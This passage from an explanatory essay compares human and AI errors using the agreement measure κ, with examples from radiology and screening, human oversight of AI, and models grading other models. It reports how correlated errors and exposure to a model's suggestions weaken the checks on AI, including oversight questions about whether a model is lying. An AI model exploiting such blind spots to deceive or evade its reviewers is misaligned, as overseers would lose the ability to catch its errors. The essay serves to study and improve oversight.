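Medical images provide a test outside the laboratory. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists and an AI tool looked for fractures in children with brittle bones. At least five radiologists contradicted the tool 86 times, and they were right 76 of those times (88%). In those 76 cases, the tool had missed a fracture 52 times and raised a false alarm 24 times. Always siding with a clear majority of radiologists would have settled most of these disagreements correctly, but the tool would then have corrected almost none of the radiologists' errors.

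AI seems to catch some cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reviewed 12 interval cancers, which appear between two rounds of breast screening. Expert reviewers judged that radiologists had overlooked visible signs in five of them, and the AI gave all five its highest risk score. In Danish screening data, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* found that an AI system set to be about as accurate as the first radiologist detected more interval cancers than the radiologist did, but fewer of the cancers detected at screening.

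The way such studies identify cancers exaggerates this difference. Radiologists found the screen-detected cancers themselves, so they are almost bound to do well on them, and interval cancers are by definition those that screening missed. The sizes of the cancers are more informative. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, which examined 26 cancers on which AI and people disagreed, those that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. If this holds in larger samples, a referee could use the size of a suspicious area to help decide whether to trust the AI or the person.

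A person who gets better with AI advice may just be copying a more accurate AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* therefore recommends a stricter test: whether the person and the AI together beat both the AI alone and the person alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, applied this test to 3,957 questions of the kind people face when supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They recruited 416 raters and took the most common answer from three of them on each question. The table compares these answers with those of a Claude Sonnet model.

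| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

κ is about 0.39 here. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, and a perfect referee would have reached 78.0%. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller on easier work.

An imperfect referee could still help. When exactly one side was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time, so a referee has to choose correctly in more than 55% of these cases to beat always following Sonnet. Shi and colleagues tried to build such a referee from the confidence of people and models, in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals and pairings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the referee scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the better of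 the two sides.

The confidence signals were too weak. When one correct and one incorrect answer from Sonnet were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 73% of the time. The figure for agreement among the raters was 64%, compared with 50% for chance. Confidence was more useful for Steyvers and colleagues, perhaps because people can tell when a picture is too noisy to recognise but not when an answer is deceptive.

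Even nearly independent errors don't solve this problem. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two fine-tuned language models, combined into one, with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. The models were right on 56 pitches and the experts on 37, but both were right on only 24, which gives a κ of about 0.03. At least one side was right on 77.5% of the pitches, but the paper offers no rule for choosing between the two when they disagree.

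### Errors that people share after seeing the answer

In most of these comparisons, people answered without seeing the network's answer. A reviewer usually sees it, which can lead them to repeat the network's error. Shi and colleagues showed other raters up to three answers that Sonnet had identified as likely, in random order and with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 percentage points on the others.

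These figures imply that κ rose from about 0.39 to about 0.62, and the share of questions both got wrong rose from 22% to nearly 28%. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't show that the assistance caused the change. But the raters' choices suggest they found the wrong answers persuasive. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about emotional conversations.

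In the fracture study, AI advice also raised agreement between radiologists about each examination, from 0.52 to 0.74. Some of this increase is probably agreement on correct answers, which is the purpose of the tool, but a second radiologist who has seen the same advice is no longer a fully independent check.

Shared errors cause a further problem when people don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a person who makes numerical estimates and can adjust them using an AI's estimates. The person can be sure of benefiting only if

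shared error < minimum usefulness × human noise

Shared error is the largest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's that the person considers possible. Minimum usefulness is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. Human noise is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is unrelated to the truth. If the errors are independent or tend to be opposite, any AI with some minimum usefulness can help the person. If the errors are shared, the AI has to be better or the person worse for the AI to help, and at some point it makes more sense to let the AI decide alone.

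Real forecasts fall on the less favourable side of this condition. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

### Networks as checks on other networks

If people are slow or expensive, a second network could do the checking. The 2020 image experiments suggested that this would work poorly, because networks of different designs had a high κ with one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) had found the same on ordinary photographs in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared every pair of 66 ImageNet networks. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.6, although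 wrong labels in ImageNet account for some of it.

Mania and colleagues welcomed this overlap in errors because it helped explain why researchers could reuse the same test photographs for years without fitting their networks to quirks of the test set. If new networks mostly repeat the errors of old ones, each new test adds little risk of such fitting. But the overlap also makes a second network less useful as a second opinion. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) adds that a weaker network is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong, and that this becomes rarer as the gap in accuracy grows.

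Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models tested on questions with four options, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. Among 349 models tested on a harder set, mostly with ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices.

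Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If every model independently picked the three wrong options with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, two models that both answered wrongly would still choose the same option 44.5% of the time. The 60% agreement rate therefore includes some agreement that comes from the questions rather than from any similarity between the models, though this hardly matters to someone who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes.

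Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted κ to account for which wrong answer a model chooses and how sure it is. Their measure, CAPA, keeps κ's formula but redefines observed and expected agreement. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement assumes two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models might be certain of every answer and right on the same half of a set of four-option questions. If they always choose different wrong options on the other half, κ is 1 but CAPA is 0.25. If they always choose the same wrong options, both measures are 1.

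Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models that grade other models. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

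Kim and colleagues explain that a judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, so a weaker model is a particularly poor judge of a stronger one.

Shared judgements can also affect people who never see the models. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them was not a shared error.

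### Do stronger models agree more in their mistakes?

Evidence suggests that language models make more similar errors as they become more accurate. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, which measures how much models' mistakes overlap, was higher in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models more often chose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

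Faulty answer keys, which create shared errors, could produce part of this trend. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions and the models answer those questions correctly, they account for about 6% of the errors counted against a model with 50% accuracy, but 30% for a model with 90% accuracy. The problem seems small in at least one other test. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The models erred on the same items in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.65. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspicious answers changed their shared error by only about 5%.

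It isn't clear how much the choice of developer matters. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared slightly more errors, but among the 15 small models, those in the same family were not detectably more alike than those in different families. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a weak safeguard.

In the available comparisons, people are a more independent check on a model than another model is. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed with one another about which word puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although it measured the two kinds of agreement somewhat differently. In the oversight tasks of Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with a Gemini model's, while people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with either model's.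 A perfect referee choosing between the two models' answers would have reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% when choosing between a model's answers and people's.

### Errors that a reviewer can foresee

The case for a low κ assumes that the reviewer checks every answer. Reviewers often have time for only some of them, and they tend to choose the ones that seem difficult. Human-like errors could then be easier to catch, because they occur where people expect them.

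Suppose a network and a reviewer each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 cases, and the reviewer has time to check only the 200 cases that the reviewer considers hardest. If κ is 0.5, the two share 55 errors. If the 200 cases include 80 of the network's errors, including all 55 shared ones, the reviewer catches the other 25. If κ is 0 and the network's errors are spread evenly, the 200 cases include only 20 of them, so the reviewer catches at most 20. With time to check all 1,000 cases, the reviewer would catch 45 errors if κ is 0.5 and 90 if κ is 0.

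The numbers are invented, but they show that a lower κ can help one review procedure and harm another. They also show that human-like errors are safer only if reviewers look in the right places. Schneier and Sanders, like Rathkopf and Heinrichs, worry about strange machine errors and argue that reviewers do look in the right places, but neither pair tests this.

Meding and colleagues found, using pairs of photographs, that people can foresee many errors. But this doesn't show that human-like errors are easier to foresee than others. A direct test would give reviewers several equally accurate networks with different values of κ and count how many of each network's errors they catch.

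Steyvers and colleagues point out a related conflict between two research goals. Scientists who want to model human vision try to raise the correlation between people and networks, while those who want networks to give people useful advice should try to lower it. A network that copied every human error would be an excellent model of a person but couldn't help that person catch mistakes.

### Costs and error standards

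κ doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show cancer, and makes ten errors, five missed cancers and five false alarms. Two networks make the same numbers of each error. Network A misses the same five cancers but raises false alarms on other patients. Network B raises the same five false alarms but misses five other cancers. Each has a κ of about 0.49 with the radiologist. Yet the radiologist and network A together miss five cancers, while with network B at least one of them detects every cancer.

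Real systems also produce misses and false alarms in very different proportions. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI services checking CT scans for bleeding inside the skull missed 45 cases and raised 293 false alarms. Radiologists who could see the AI's results missed 12 cases and raised 4 false alarms. Anyone deciding whether to use the AI alone has to weigh the 33 additional missed bleeds separately from the 289 additional false alarms.

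The balance between false positives and false negatives depends partly on a threshold that people choose. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, which combined results from breast-screening studies, raising the score at which the AI flags a mammogram from 3 to 9 reduced the proportion of false positives from about 72% to 11% but increased the proportion of false negatives from 0.02% to 0.12%. Changing the threshold can also alter the network's κ with radiologists, even though the network still analyses each image in the same way. The right threshold depends on the harm from missed cancers and unnecessary examinations, not on which threshold gives the higher κ.

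A low κ is therefore not enough reason to hold machines to a stricter standard than people. That would take separate evidence that the unshared errors are more harmful or escape review more often. A low κ also doesn't justify a laxer standard on the assumption that people will catch the errors. The raters in the oversight experiment knew the right answer to over a third of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but to only about a fifth after seeing its suggestions.

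It also matters whether the network works alongside the person or replaces them. A hospital that replaces a radiologist with an equally accurate network will have just as many errors as before, whatever the κ between them, but if κ is low, most of the errors will affect different patients.
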